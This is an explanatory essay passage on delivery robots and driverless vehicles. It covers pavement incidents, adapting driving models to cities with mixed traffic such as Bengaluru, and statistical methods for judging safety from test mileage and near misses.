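Engineers usually treat a full stop as the safe response when a slow robot cannot determine how to proceed. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. He accelerated to get around it, the robot stopped abruptly, and he ran into it. He said his scooter had malfunctioned since then, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

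Serve said that its software, which is meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them, had instead got in Chaney's way, and that the stop was the robot's "fail-safe state". It promised improvements. Two people walking towards each other sometimes make a similar mistake and step aside in the same direction, but they soon settle it with a glance or a gesture, whereas Chaney had no such signal from the robot. He asked Serve to set up an accessibility council.

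Delivery robots can get in the way of emergency services and wheelchair users. Within days of Chaney's collision, someone filmed a Serve robot blocking a fire engine on an emergency call in Hollywood. Three years earlier, in September 2022, another Serve robot had rolled through a taped-off crime scene. A robot that stops on a dropped kerb can leave a wheelchair user stranded in the road.

Robots can also block a pavement together. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots bunched up on a Chicago pavement as they left their station for the day. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that had rerouted them all at once, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). As in the Wuhan taxi stoppage, one fault affected many vehicles, but the consequences were far milder.

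### Who gives way

*Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun believes people have a right to the pavement and robots do not. Field studies suggest that people often give way to robots anyway.

*Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022) is based on five days of video of Starship robots at ten sites on the Northern Arizona University campus. It uses post-encroachment time, the interval between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it, to rate each encounter. Unlike time to collision, this measure doesn't assume that both parties keep the same speed and direction. If the interval is one second, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second was 1.4 metres from the spot when the robot cleared it, and a cyclist riding at 5 metres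 per second was 5 metres away.

Moderate and dangerous conflicts clustered near narrow and intersecting paths with no markings to show where people should walk or ride. Encounters were more severe when the robot crossed someone's intended path, and the pedestrian or cyclist often took evasive action. Gehrke and colleagues separately surveyed people on campus, showing them videos of someone dodging an oncoming robot. Pedestrians were generally more comfortable than cyclists with sharing paths, and frequent customers of the delivery service tended to be more at ease with dodging. The campus had had robots since 2019 and its population was mostly young, so people in other cities may be less tolerant.

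*Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews earlier observations in which bystanders cleared space for robots and adjusted to their movements. In Tallinn, passers-by freed robots stuck in snow, perhaps partly because they found them cute. Robots also cannot press the button at a pedestrian crossing, and *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) describes a window cleaner who stopped work to let some robots through. Such help keeps a service running but hides how often the robots fail on their own. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes the ethical objection that the helpers work unpaid for a delivery company.

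People's willingness to make room matters more in a crowd, but even a planner that expected cooperation failed above 0.8 people per square metre in the cafeteria experiment described earlier. The distance a robot must keep from people also determines whether it can get through. A robot 60 centimetres wide needs a gap of 1.6 metres if it must stay 50 centimetres from everyone, but only one metre if it may pass at 20 centimetres. Where people stand 1.2 metres apart, it can pass only with the smaller distance. Passing that close may feel normal to people in one city and like being pushed in another.

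There is little evidence for choosing that distance city by city. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) finds that research on robots in busy public streets is still limited, and that some of it took place on short stretches chosen in advance. The Arizona and Tallinn observations and the cafeteria experiment each cover a single place and use different methods, so they cannot show whether people in one culture yield to robots more readily than people in another. To find out, researchers could send the same robot, with the same settings, along equally crowded pavements in two countries and record whether the robot or the pedestrian changed course first and how closely they passed.

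### Counting incidents

Nobody can yet calculate a reliable injury rate for pavement robots in the United States. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, told the Inquirer that the robots are not motor vehicles under the law that governs the agency, and the newspaper found no federal agency that tracks complaints about them. Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours. Avride's report of the bump in Philadelphia was the first the state had received. Gordon-Washington needed about ten phone calls to report it herself. Avride has no public figures for incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates.

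Chicago has more data, but the counts differ widely. Serve and Coco reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. An incident form included in a petition against the robots has collected more than 1,000 entries. Nobody has verified these entries, and some might describe problems, such as a blocked doorway, that the companies' reports leave out. The true number of injuries could be close to the companies' count or well above it.

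Even a complete count would need a baseline. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, argues that robots make the city safer because each trip replaces one by car (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*). If so, injuries per delivery would be a fairer measure than injuries per mile. Researchers would also have to count serious injuries separately from scratches. The result would depend on which vehicles the robots replace, which varies by city. In much of urban India, a robot would replace a courier on a scooter, who belongs to the group with the most road deaths.

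### Other cities, other pavements

Behaviour designed for one city may not suit another, even in the same country. Burk Chun said that Serve's cautious routing, designed for fast, busy junctions in Los Angeles, did not suit Miami Beach, where drivers tend to cruise. In Los Angeles, where goats are an unusual sight, a robot froze in front of a pet baby goat. Goats are common on many Indian streets. These are company anecdotes without figures, but they fit the earlier account of distribution shift.

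The condition of the ground may be a greater obstacle than the crowd. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* suggests that delivery robots have similar difficulties on pavements to people with mobility disabilities, so a high kerb or missing slab that stops a wheelchair can also stop a robot. Bad weather adds to the problem. Popular Science describes one Coco robot submerged in flood water in Los Angeles and another spinning its wheels in snow. In monsoon cities, robots would face flooding every year.

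Where traders fill the pavement or there is no pavement, pedestrians walk in the road, and a robot would have to join them. Suppose a scooter travelling at 30 kilometres an hour is following a van, which swerves to reveal a robot 10 metres ahead, moving in the same direction at about 6 kilometres an hour. The rider has 1.5 seconds before reaching the robot and needs about one second to react. On the road, the robot's low speed adds to the danger because it increases the difference in speed between the robot and the scooter. A rider who falls at 30 kilometres an hour can suffer severe injuries, even if the robot is light.

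### Driverless vans

Driverless delivery vans avoid many of these problems because they use the road. Chinese companies such as Neolix and Zelos build them without a cab, to carry parcels between depots, shops and collection points. A van with nobody on board can drive slowly and brake hard, and its operator can schedule it for quiet hours. But it still has to get through the same junctions as a taxi, and if it waits too long, it holds up everyone behind it.

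In July 2026, logistics companies in Shenzhen were running 837 such vehicles on 2,890 routes covering about 13,000 kilometres of road, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026). That is about three and a half routes per vehicle. An engineer can check a few regular routes junction by junction, but not every trip a taxi passenger might request. The vans' operational design domain can therefore be much narrower than a taxi's, even within the same city.

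Drone recordings by Wang and colleagues showed mixed traffic at two junctions in Shenzhen. If the vans regularly pass through junctions like those, their record would be more relevant to Bengaluru or Jakarta than a driverless taxi's record in Phoenix. Xinhua's totals do not show which junctions the vans pass through, how far they have driven or how many crashes they have had.

Neolix is now expanding abroad and raised nearly $400 million in October 2026 (Sia, 2026, *Neolix Raises Nearly $400 Million to Accelerate Global Expansion and Commercial Deployment*). Its priority markets are the Middle East, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia (Browning, 2026, *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*). A partnership with the delivery company iMile adds Latin America and Australia (Gasgoo, 2026, *Neolix, iMile Form Strategic Partnership to Drive Overseas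 Autonomous Delivery*). These plans don't yet show how the vans would cope with traffic in Manila or São Paulo.

Companies choose markets based on wages as well as traffic. Neolix's executive president, Will Zhao, told Browning that the expansion was "a labour story before it's a technology story", and that demand came from places with ageing workforces and too few drivers. Where couriers are plentiful and poorly paid, a van may not be worth buying even if it drives well. If Indian or African cities have few driverless vans, that would therefore be weak evidence that the technology had failed there.

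## Retraining on local data

A company entering a city with mixed traffic usually has to adapt its software first. It can train a new model on local recordings, or fine-tune an existing one by continuing its training on local examples. Other methods need fewer labels or fewer recordings, and developers often combine several.

| Method | What it needs from the new city | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
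| Training from scratch | A large labelled set | Discards what the model learned elsewhere |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller labelled set | The model may get worse at what it could already do |
| Adaptation with unlabelled images | Recordings without labels | The model's wrong guesses become training labels |
| Joint training or replay | Local recordings, used alongside older ones | The company needs old and new data in one place |
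| Simulation | A map, or recordings from which to model traffic | Simulated riders may not behave like real ones |

Labels cost much less for a planner than for recognition, because the recorded driver's actions serve as the planner's labels, while people have to draw the boxes and outlines used for recognition.

Much of what a driving model learns in one country is useful in another, so training from scratch is rarely the best choice. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, found that its system improved more in every region when trained on British, American and German data together than when trained on local data alone, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

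### Labelling Bengaluru's traffic

UVH-26, presented in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, illustrates the work needed to build a labelled local dataset. A team at the Indian Institute of Science collected daytime images from about 2,800 police cameras in Bengaluru in February 2025. Paid experts labelled about 3,000 images with 14 vehicle classes, and the team fine-tuned several detectors on them. The team then selected more images, choosing those that were crowded or that the detectors disagreed on, because correcting their labels would be most useful.

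The best detector drew draft boxes, and 565 students corrected them in an online competition. About five students checked each image. The experts had already labelled a third of the images the students saw. These were mixed in unannounced to measure each student's accuracy. A majority vote decided each vehicle's class. The first release has 26,646 images and about 316,000 boxes. The students left about 83% of the draft annotations unchanged, so the drafts saved a lot of work, but the students could also have missed errors that looked plausible.

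Six detectors fine-tuned on these images scored 8.4 to 31.5 percentage points higher on mAP50:95 than the same detectors trained only on COCO, a general photo collection. The best, RT-DETR-X, rose from 40.3% to 67.1%. Its score rose from 25.1% to 61.7% on buses and from 31.0% to 66.6% on trucks, but only from 64.9% to 72.9% on cars. Another detector, DAMO-YOLO-L, did no better on cars after local training.

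The comparison covers only cars, buses and trucks. COCO has no auto-rickshaws, and its boxes for two-wheelers leave out the rider, so the team could not fairly compare scores for either. The gain for the most common vehicles in the city is therefore unknown.

Fixed traffic cameras also view the road from above, while a car's cameras view it from street level. The team found the largest gains for buses and trucks, which look most different from above, so the detectors were partly learning a new viewpoint. A carmaker that installed the Bengaluru detectors in a vehicle would probably not get the same improvement, given how much accuracy the D-FINE detector lost when it switched viewpoint. Continuous video from fixed cameras might be more useful for forecasting, because it would show how thousands of riders pass through the same junction.

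### Self-training and its errors

*BoMuDANet*, a method from 2020, avoids labelling Indian images at all. In Kothandaraman, Chandra and Manocha (2020), in *BoMuDANet*, the software works as follows:

1. It trains a separate segmentation model on each of several labelled datasets, such as Cityscapes, the American BDD100K and images from a video game. During training, a second network tries to tell whether a predicted label map came from a labelled image or an Indian one. The segmentation model learns to make the two hard to distinguish.
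2. It selects the dataset whose label maps are hardest to tell from the Indian ones. This was BDD100K, and the model trained on it becomes the first teacher.
3. The teacher labels every pixel of the Indian images with its most probable class. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
4. A new model trains on the labelled American images and the pseudo-labelled Indian ones, while also learning to match the predictions of the other models from step 1.
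5. The new model becomes the teacher, and the software repeats steps 3 and 4.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = λ₁ L_labelled + λ₂ L_pseudo + λ₃ L_match

The middle term can reinforce errors. Suppose the teacher gives a patch of motorcycle a 55% probability of being a car and 45% of being a motorcycle. The pseudo-label is just "car". A student that also gives "car" 55% receives a penalty of −ln 0.55, or 0.60. If it raises that probability to 90%, the penalty falls to 0.11. The student is now more confident in a wrong answer without any new evidence, and it will probably pass the error on when it becomes the teacher.

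Something similar appears to have happened in one experiment, which used BDD100K, the video game and SynScapes (a set of computer-generated street images). The table gives the IoU on Indian roads, in percent.

| Class | SynScapes model | BDD100K model (first teacher) | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 27.3 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Rider | 23.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Bus | 18.4 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
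| Mean of all 18 classes | 31.6 | 35.8 | 36.9 |

The American model was the best of the three teachers on average but the worst on motorcycles and riders. Self-training raised the mean across classes but made those two slightly worse, although the SynScapes model had been much better at them.

Discarding low-confidence pseudo-labels lowered the mean IoU by 4.5% when Kothandaraman and colleagues tried it. Starting from a stronger adaptation method helped more. In that experiment, self-training raised the motorcycle score from 9.4 to 13.4, which is still far too low for streets with many motorcycles.

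The method labelled 87.18% of pixels correctly, but large, easy areas such as road and sky account for much of that figure. Its best mean IoU was 39.2. The same type of network reached 66.6 when Varma and colleagues trained it on labelled Indian images, though with a somewhat different list of classes. None of the source datasets contained auto-rickshaws, so the software tried to identify them by relabelling doubtful pixels of similar vehicles, and reached an IoU of only about 12 for that class.

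A newer approach keeps adapting the model while it is in use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) took a driving model trained only in Boston and tested it on recordings from three districts of Singapore. The model's planned paths led to collisions in 0.01% of cases in Boston and in 0.10% to 0.51% in Singapore. Adaptation removed between 8.0% and 45.5% of that increase, depending on the district. Adapting the model during use would complicate approval, because the model on the road would no longer be exactly the one engineers had tested.

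### Adding a city without forgetting

Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) distinguishes domain adaptation, which focuses mainly on performance in the new setting, from continual learning, which is also meant to preserve performance in the old one.

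A taxi that drives only in Bengaluru doesn't need what its model learned about the streets of Phoenix, but it may still need the older training data for rare events, such as a tyre lying in the road, that are missing from the new recordings. A company could keep a separate model for each city, but it would then have to repeat every correction and test for each model.

Joint training avoids forgetting by using all the data together. Replay is cheaper. The developer stores a small sample of old situations and mixes it with the new ones, for example by minimising

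L = L_new + 0.25 × L_old

where L_old is the error on the stored sample. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, used this weight in a test of several ways to update a planner. They took two trained planners and updated each on seven groups of recorded scenarios, one group after another. Some updates changed all the planner's weights, while others trained only adapters, which are small added layers. The table gives closed-loop driving scores from the main run, on a scale from 0 to 1.

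| Update | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All weights | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |

Replay helped a lot, but no method measurably improved on the original planner. On a larger set of 720 scenarios, every final version the team tested did worse than the original. Joint training recovered much of the loss but did not beat the original either. The order of updates also mattered. With adapters alone, Diffusion Planner finished at 0.776 when updated on the groups in reverse order.

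The damage was easy to miss in open-loop tests. PlanTF's closed-loop score fell in all 12 runs, but in 6 of them its planned paths ended up closer to those of human drivers.

These groups represent types of scenario, not regions, and they come from the cities in nuPlan. A planner might gain more from Indian recordings because it has more to learn from them, but it might also forget more. For new cities, Xu and colleagues recommend replay and small updates, along with measures that engineers could use to determine when full retraining is needed.

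### Practising in simulation

A planner can also practise in a simulated version of the city. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, present NOMAD, a method that needs no recordings of local driving. They first trained a model to imitate drivers in Boston. They then built a simulator from Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, and put copies of the model in control of the vehicles. Each copy earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged it from driving too differently from the Boston drivers.

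The Boston model reached its destination in 42% of Singapore scenarios before this practice and in 87% to 94% afterwards, depending on the version. A model that only copied 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore, about eight hours of traffic, reached its destination in 55%. When the team combined those recordings with practice in simulation, the result was only modestly better than NOMAD's.

Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% of scenarios to 0.9%, while collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The model had learned Singapore's road layout and how to drive on the left. But the other vehicles in the main tests ran the same software, and none of them was modelled as a scooter. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture, so the result gives little indication of how the model would cope at a junction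 where riders claim gaps by edging forward.

To let a car practice edging out into traffic thousands of times without endangering anyone, a developer would need simulated riders trained on local recordings, perhaps from drones. But the recordings show how riders respond to human drivers, and riders may treat a hesitant driverless car differently.

Simulated images can help recognition in a similar way. *CityGen* (2026) generates street images in the style of a target city, trains models on them and then fine-tunes the models on real images. This method addresses differences in how cities look, but not in how people drive.

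### How much local data is enough

Wayve reports that its driving system approached its British performance in the United States after training on 500 hours of American data, collected in eight weeks. Performance improved fivefold after the first 100 hours, and the next 400 brought a 40-fold improvement, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. In Germany, the system performed three times better without local training than it had at first in the United States.

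UKTN (2025) reports that performance in Japan doubled within a month by the company's internal measure. According to EVMagz, only 1% of the training data was local at that stage, and 2% after three months.

These figures are all relative. A 40-fold improvement would mean the car needs help every 20 kilometres if it started at every half kilometre, but every 400 kilometres if it started at every 10. A 1% share is equally hard to interpret, since it could be ten hours or a thousand.

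Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a tour of 90 cities with a single model and no retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14%). The tour included more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, but Wayve's account omits how often the supervisors took over. By early 2026 the company had driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor. The range is wide, but most of the traffic in these places is orderly compared with Chennai's.

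Wayve and Uber launched a taxi service in London in September (Wayve, 2026). Outsiders can now watch the system in use, but they cannot yet see how the cars perform alone, because the cars have private-hire licences, which require a human driver. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) reports that no one has yet used the separate permit route for driverless taxis.

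Academic tests partly support the claim that a little local data can greatly improve performance. Paturkar and colleagues achieved large gains with only 566 Indian clips, but eight hours of traffic data from Singapore were not enough to train a good planner by copying alone.

Part of the benefit of local data comes from memorising particular streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two models, which then lost about 11 points out of 100 on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one elsewhere. A model that received no images, and so could not recognise a street, lost only 3.3 points. In a separate comparison, the standard training data helped mostly in places that a training drive had passed. Memorising streets is useful for a taxi with a fixed service area, but much less so for a private car whose owner may take it anywhere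 in India.

The amount of local data needed also depends on how rare the important events are. If a cart pulls out in front of the car once every 10 hours, 500 hours of driving will contain about 50 examples, but only two or three of an event that occurs once every 200 hours. Wayve's 500 hours covered a move between two countries where most drivers keep to lanes, so that figure would be a poor estimate of the data needed for Bengaluru.

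### When recordings cannot leave the country

A company that collects enough recordings may still be unable to use them where it trains its models. Street video contains faces, number plates and precise locations, so a government may require companies to store it locally or seek approval before exporting it. China's data laws kept Tesla from training on recordings from its cars in China.

A company can train inside the country if it has enough computers and engineers there. Joint training is then difficult because the old and new recordings are in different places. Replay is easier to arrange because it uses only a small set of old samples. Li and colleagues stored at most 3,072, and a company could bring that many into the country if the rules where they were recorded allow it.

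A developer could also use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own recordings and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Regulators might still object, because a model can retain some of what it was trained on. Poh and colleagues found that their models could predict roads outside the cameras' view in places that appeared in the training data. A rule meant to keep detailed maps in the country might therefore have to cover the model too.

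The UVH-26 team anonymised its images before release by blurring faces and number plates and removing camera names, but a recognisable junction still reveals where an image was taken. Export rules can also slow repairs, since an engineer in another country may not be allowed to watch the video of a failure.

### Indian developers

Indian companies can record driving data and train on it in the same country, which gives them an advantage over foreign rivals. Minus Zero, a start-up in Bengaluru, has demonstrated a driverless vehicle on a campus. Autocar Professional's *Minus Zero Introduces AI-Based Autopilot System for Indian Roads* reports that the company later expected an autopilot system for carmakers to be ready for production within two years. Kartik and Das (2025) report in Mint's *Software design now for driverless startup* that the company turned to driver assistance after the government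 announced that India would not move towards driverless cars. Its plans therefore reflect the market as well as the state of its technology.

Swaayatt Robots, in Bhopal, has focused on roads without lanes. The Indian magazine Open lists demonstrations of obstacle avoidance, driving without a detailed map and negotiating with oncoming traffic. According to *Self-Driving on Indian Roads*, the company trains its software by having many simulated road users learn together, and a video shows one of its cars on narrow roads in Bhopal. AutoTechInsight's *India-based autonomous driving startup Swaayatt Robots raises $4 million* reports that the company has raised $4 million and planned a demonstration at 100 kilometres an hour.

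Swaayatt's training resembles NOMAD's, but NOMAD's success rate was measured in a simulator without scooters, and Swaayatt's evidence is a video of a car on a real Indian road. Like the bloggers' videos of Tesla's V14, it does not show how often the system fails. For readers to judge that, the company would have to publish how many drives it attempted, how far the car went and how often the safety driver took over.

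### Learning unsafe habits

Local recordings can pass on the traffic violations discussed earlier, and they can also make dangerous habits look safe. Suppose that squeezing past a scooter with 30 centimetres to spare causes a collision once in 100,000 attempts. A company that records 1,000 hours of driving with ten such passes an hour has 10,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that none of them ends in a collision, in which case the model is trained only on examples where the manoeuvre worked.

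One response is for a company to record trained local employees instead of the general public. These drivers will probably drive more safely, but they may also wait where others would edge forward, and so provide few examples of the skill the system most needs.

Another option is to filter the recordings by clearance and braking. This would discard a recording of a pass that leaves only 30 centimetres, but keep one of a driver crossing a solid line to give a cart more room. Removing every illegal manoeuvre would lose that sensible example.

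The most convincing reply is to use the recordings differently for prediction and planning. Where riders often run a particular red light, a car should learn to expect it without learning to do the same. This is straightforward when prediction and planning have separate software. In an end-to-end model, the same network may learn both from the same recordings, so the developer has to add penalties or safety checks that apply only to the car's own actions.

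Simulation can also supply the collisions that recordings lack. A car that passes many simulated scooters too closely will hit some of them and can learn to leave more room. This works only if the simulated riders behave realistically. If they always swerve out of the way, the car will learn that it can push through. Trautman warned of a similar problem with a robot that assumes everyone will give way.

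## How much testing in one place says about another

After retraining its software, a company still has to find out how often the software fails. The most direct evidence is a long drive without a serious failure, but what such a drive shows depends on how long it was and where it took place.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has serious failures independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability that it drives n kilometres without one is

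P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

A high rate would make a clean record unlikely. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for λ gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After a system drives a million kilometres without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 per million kilometres, though the true rate may be much lower. A system with a rate above that limit would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. One failure over the same distance would raise the limit to about 4.7, and two to 6.3.

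Short tests therefore show little about how often a car will crash. If a car completed California's minimum of 50,000 miles for a test phase without an injury crash, the upper limit on its injury crash rate would still be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the rate for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates.

Deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes far longer tests. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before their death rate could be compared with that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the results in miles, all at 95% confidence.

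| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

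A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would take six weeks, and calls widespread deployment the true test. But a company would then have to release thousands of cars before it knew whether they were safe enough to release. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles gave a clear result for injuries, but they only roughly match the 275-million-mile minimum for a result on deaths, which assumes that nobody dies during those miles.

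*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, over which a fleet would have about 99 deaths, but it matters more for a car much safer than a human driver. If the true death rate were 80% lower, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give 177 million miles, with only about 0.4 deaths expected. An exact calculation for small counts gives about 580 million. A large safety advantage therefore shortens the test considerably, but by less than the formula suggests.

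The 3/n limit also assumes the software and the traffic stay the same. Strictly, a company that updates its software every month is testing a new system each time, although much of the earlier evidence probably still applies. The limit assumes failures are independent as well, but one fault can affect many cars at once, as the lost connection in Wuhan did.

### An uncertain Indian benchmark

To apply this method in India, researchers would need a death rate for human drivers. The number of deaths is fairly well known. *From crash evidence to injury prevention* gives an official total of 172,890 for 2023. The total distance driven is much less certain. Researchers can estimate it by multiplying the number of registered vehicles by the average distance each one covers, but registers may include scrapped vehicles, and the average may come from a small survey.

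Suppose, as an invented example, that a register lists 300 million vehicles, that 60% to 90% of them are still in use, and that those average 5,000 to 9,000 kilometres a year. The total would be between 0.9 and 2.4 trillion kilometres, and the death rate between 7 and 19 per 100 million kilometres. A driverless fleet would have to cover 42 million kilometres without a death to match the lower rate, but only 16 million to match the higher one. Whether a fleet that had covered 20 million kilometres without a death passed would therefore depend on which estimate the researchers chose.

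Both distances are far shorter than the American minimum of 275 million miles (443 million kilometres), because the assumed death rate under human driving is much higher. A fleet could therefore pass the Indian test while killing people at ten times the American rate.

The researchers would also have to decide which deaths to count. *From crash evidence to injury prevention* attributes 28,706 of the 2023 deaths to crashes between heavy vehicles and vulnerable road users. A benchmark for cars should exclude crashes that involved no car. It should also exclude the distance that trucks and two-wheelers covered, which is no better known than the total. Kalra and Paddock note that American motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so excluding them would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. This choice would matter much more in India, where nearly half of those killed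 are two-wheeler riders.

Even in the United States, the human safety record used as a benchmark is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that was as safe as human drivers at the start of a long test might be less safe than them by the end.

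### The same software in two cities

As the example of taxis on market streets showed, an overall failure rate depends on the mix of driving. If w_s is the share of driving that takes place in situation s, and f_s is the failure rate there, the total rate is

R = Σ w_s × f_s

Take an invented system with 0.1 failures per million kilometres in ordinary traffic and 10 in dense scooter traffic. In the first city, 1% of driving is in dense scooter traffic, and in the second, 60% is. The rates per million kilometres are

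First city: 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.199

Second city: 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 10 = 6.04

The same software fails about 30 times as often in the second city. A test in the first city would be unlikely to reveal this, because a million kilometres there would include only 10,000 in dense scooter traffic. The company could expect 0.1 failures in such traffic over that distance, which gives it a 90% chance of seeing none.

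Under the 3/n rule, a million failure-free kilometres in the first city would put an upper limit of 3 per million kilometres on the overall failure rate there. Only 10,000 of those kilometres would be in dense scooter traffic, so the limit for that traffic would be 300 per million. Given this record, the rate in the second city could still be as high as 180 per million kilometres, which is 30 times the true rate.

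To bring the limit for dense traffic down to 10 failures per million kilometres, the company would need to drive 300,000 kilometres in such traffic without a failure. That would take 30 million kilometres of driving in the first city but only 500,000 in the second. Both totals are minimums, because the real system would probably fail about three times along the way.

### Reweighting results from home

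An analyst might try to predict the failure rate in a second city by weighting the failure rate measured at home in each traffic situation by how common that situation is in the second city. This is sensible when the home test covered every situation well. Drone recordings can show how common each situation is before any driverless car arrives, because this only requires measuring features of the traffic, such as how much of it is dense and how many scooters it contains.

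The prediction is unreliable because situations that are rare in the first city receive very large weights. Dense traffic is 60 times as common in the second city, so each dense-traffic failure in the first has to count 60 times. Suppose the true rate in the second city is 6 failures per million kilometres. After a million kilometres in the first city, the analyst will probably have seen no dense-traffic failure and will predict a rate close to zero. If one has occurred, the predicted rate will be about 60 per million kilometres.

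If a situation never occurs at home, its weight is undefined, because its share of driving in the new city is divided by a home share of zero. The home test also has no kilometres in that situation from which to estimate f_s, so the 3/n limit is infinite. If the analyst leaves the situation out, the calculation treats its failure rate as zero. Suppose 2% of driving in the new city is on market streets where carts reverse into traffic, and the system fails there 100 times per million kilometres. Those streets add 2 failures per million kilometres to the total, which the analyst could not have predicted from any amount of driving at home.

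Broad categories can hide a lack of relevant test data. A category called "junction with two-wheelers" might include both a signalised crossing where riders queue and an open junction where they edge forward to claim gaps. The category would then have plenty of data, but reweighting relies on its failure rate being the same in both cities. Very narrow categories make this more likely to hold but leave few test kilometres in each.

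### Near misses in place of crashes

Researchers can learn more from a short test by counting near misses. To convert these into crashes, they need to know how often one leads to the other:

crash rate = near-miss rate × probability that a near miss becomes a crash

The near-miss rate is fairly easy to measure in a new city, but the probability that a near miss becomes a crash usually comes from data collected elsewhere. If one near miss in 10,000 becomes a crash in the home city, but only one in 50,000 does in a new city where people are used to passing closely, using the home city's probability would overestimate crashes fivefold. It could also underestimate them if the new city's roads are faster or its drivers brake later.

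Evidence from the United States shows that near misses are useful for estimating crash risk, and that the relationship between the two can differ from place to place. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after accounting for factors such as road type and ramps.

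But the coefficient linking hard braking to crash rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming the model uses natural logarithms, a doubling of hard braking was associated with a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia and 1.4% higher in California. Li and colleagues suggest local traffic, infrastructure and driving behaviour as possible reasons for the difference. If the relationship differs this much between two American states, a developer has little reason to expect one found in Phoenix to hold in Bengaluru.

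How well near-crashes substitute for crashes also depends on how severe the crashes are. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving and found them useful substitutes for crashes of moderate and high severity. It left better substitutes for extreme crashes to future research, so near-crashes are least well tested as substitutes for the crashes most likely to kill.

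Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate crashes from near misses alone. Researchers record the shortest time to collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the values below a threshold u, and extend the curve to zero, where a collision occurs. In a common version,

P(crash, given a near miss) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how spread out the values below the threshold are, and ξ describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. With u at 1.5 seconds and σ at 0.3, a ξ of −0.1 means about one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash. The rate rises to one in 148 when ξ is 0, where the formula becomes e^(−u/σ), and to one in 58 when ξ is 0.1. With about 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is roughly 0.1, so all three rates could fit the same data. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly calls the assumptions about the shape of this tail strong and hard to verify. It considers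 near-miss measures reliable for ranking the severity of situations but unreliable for calculating absolute risk.

### Do near misses predict crashes in mixed traffic?

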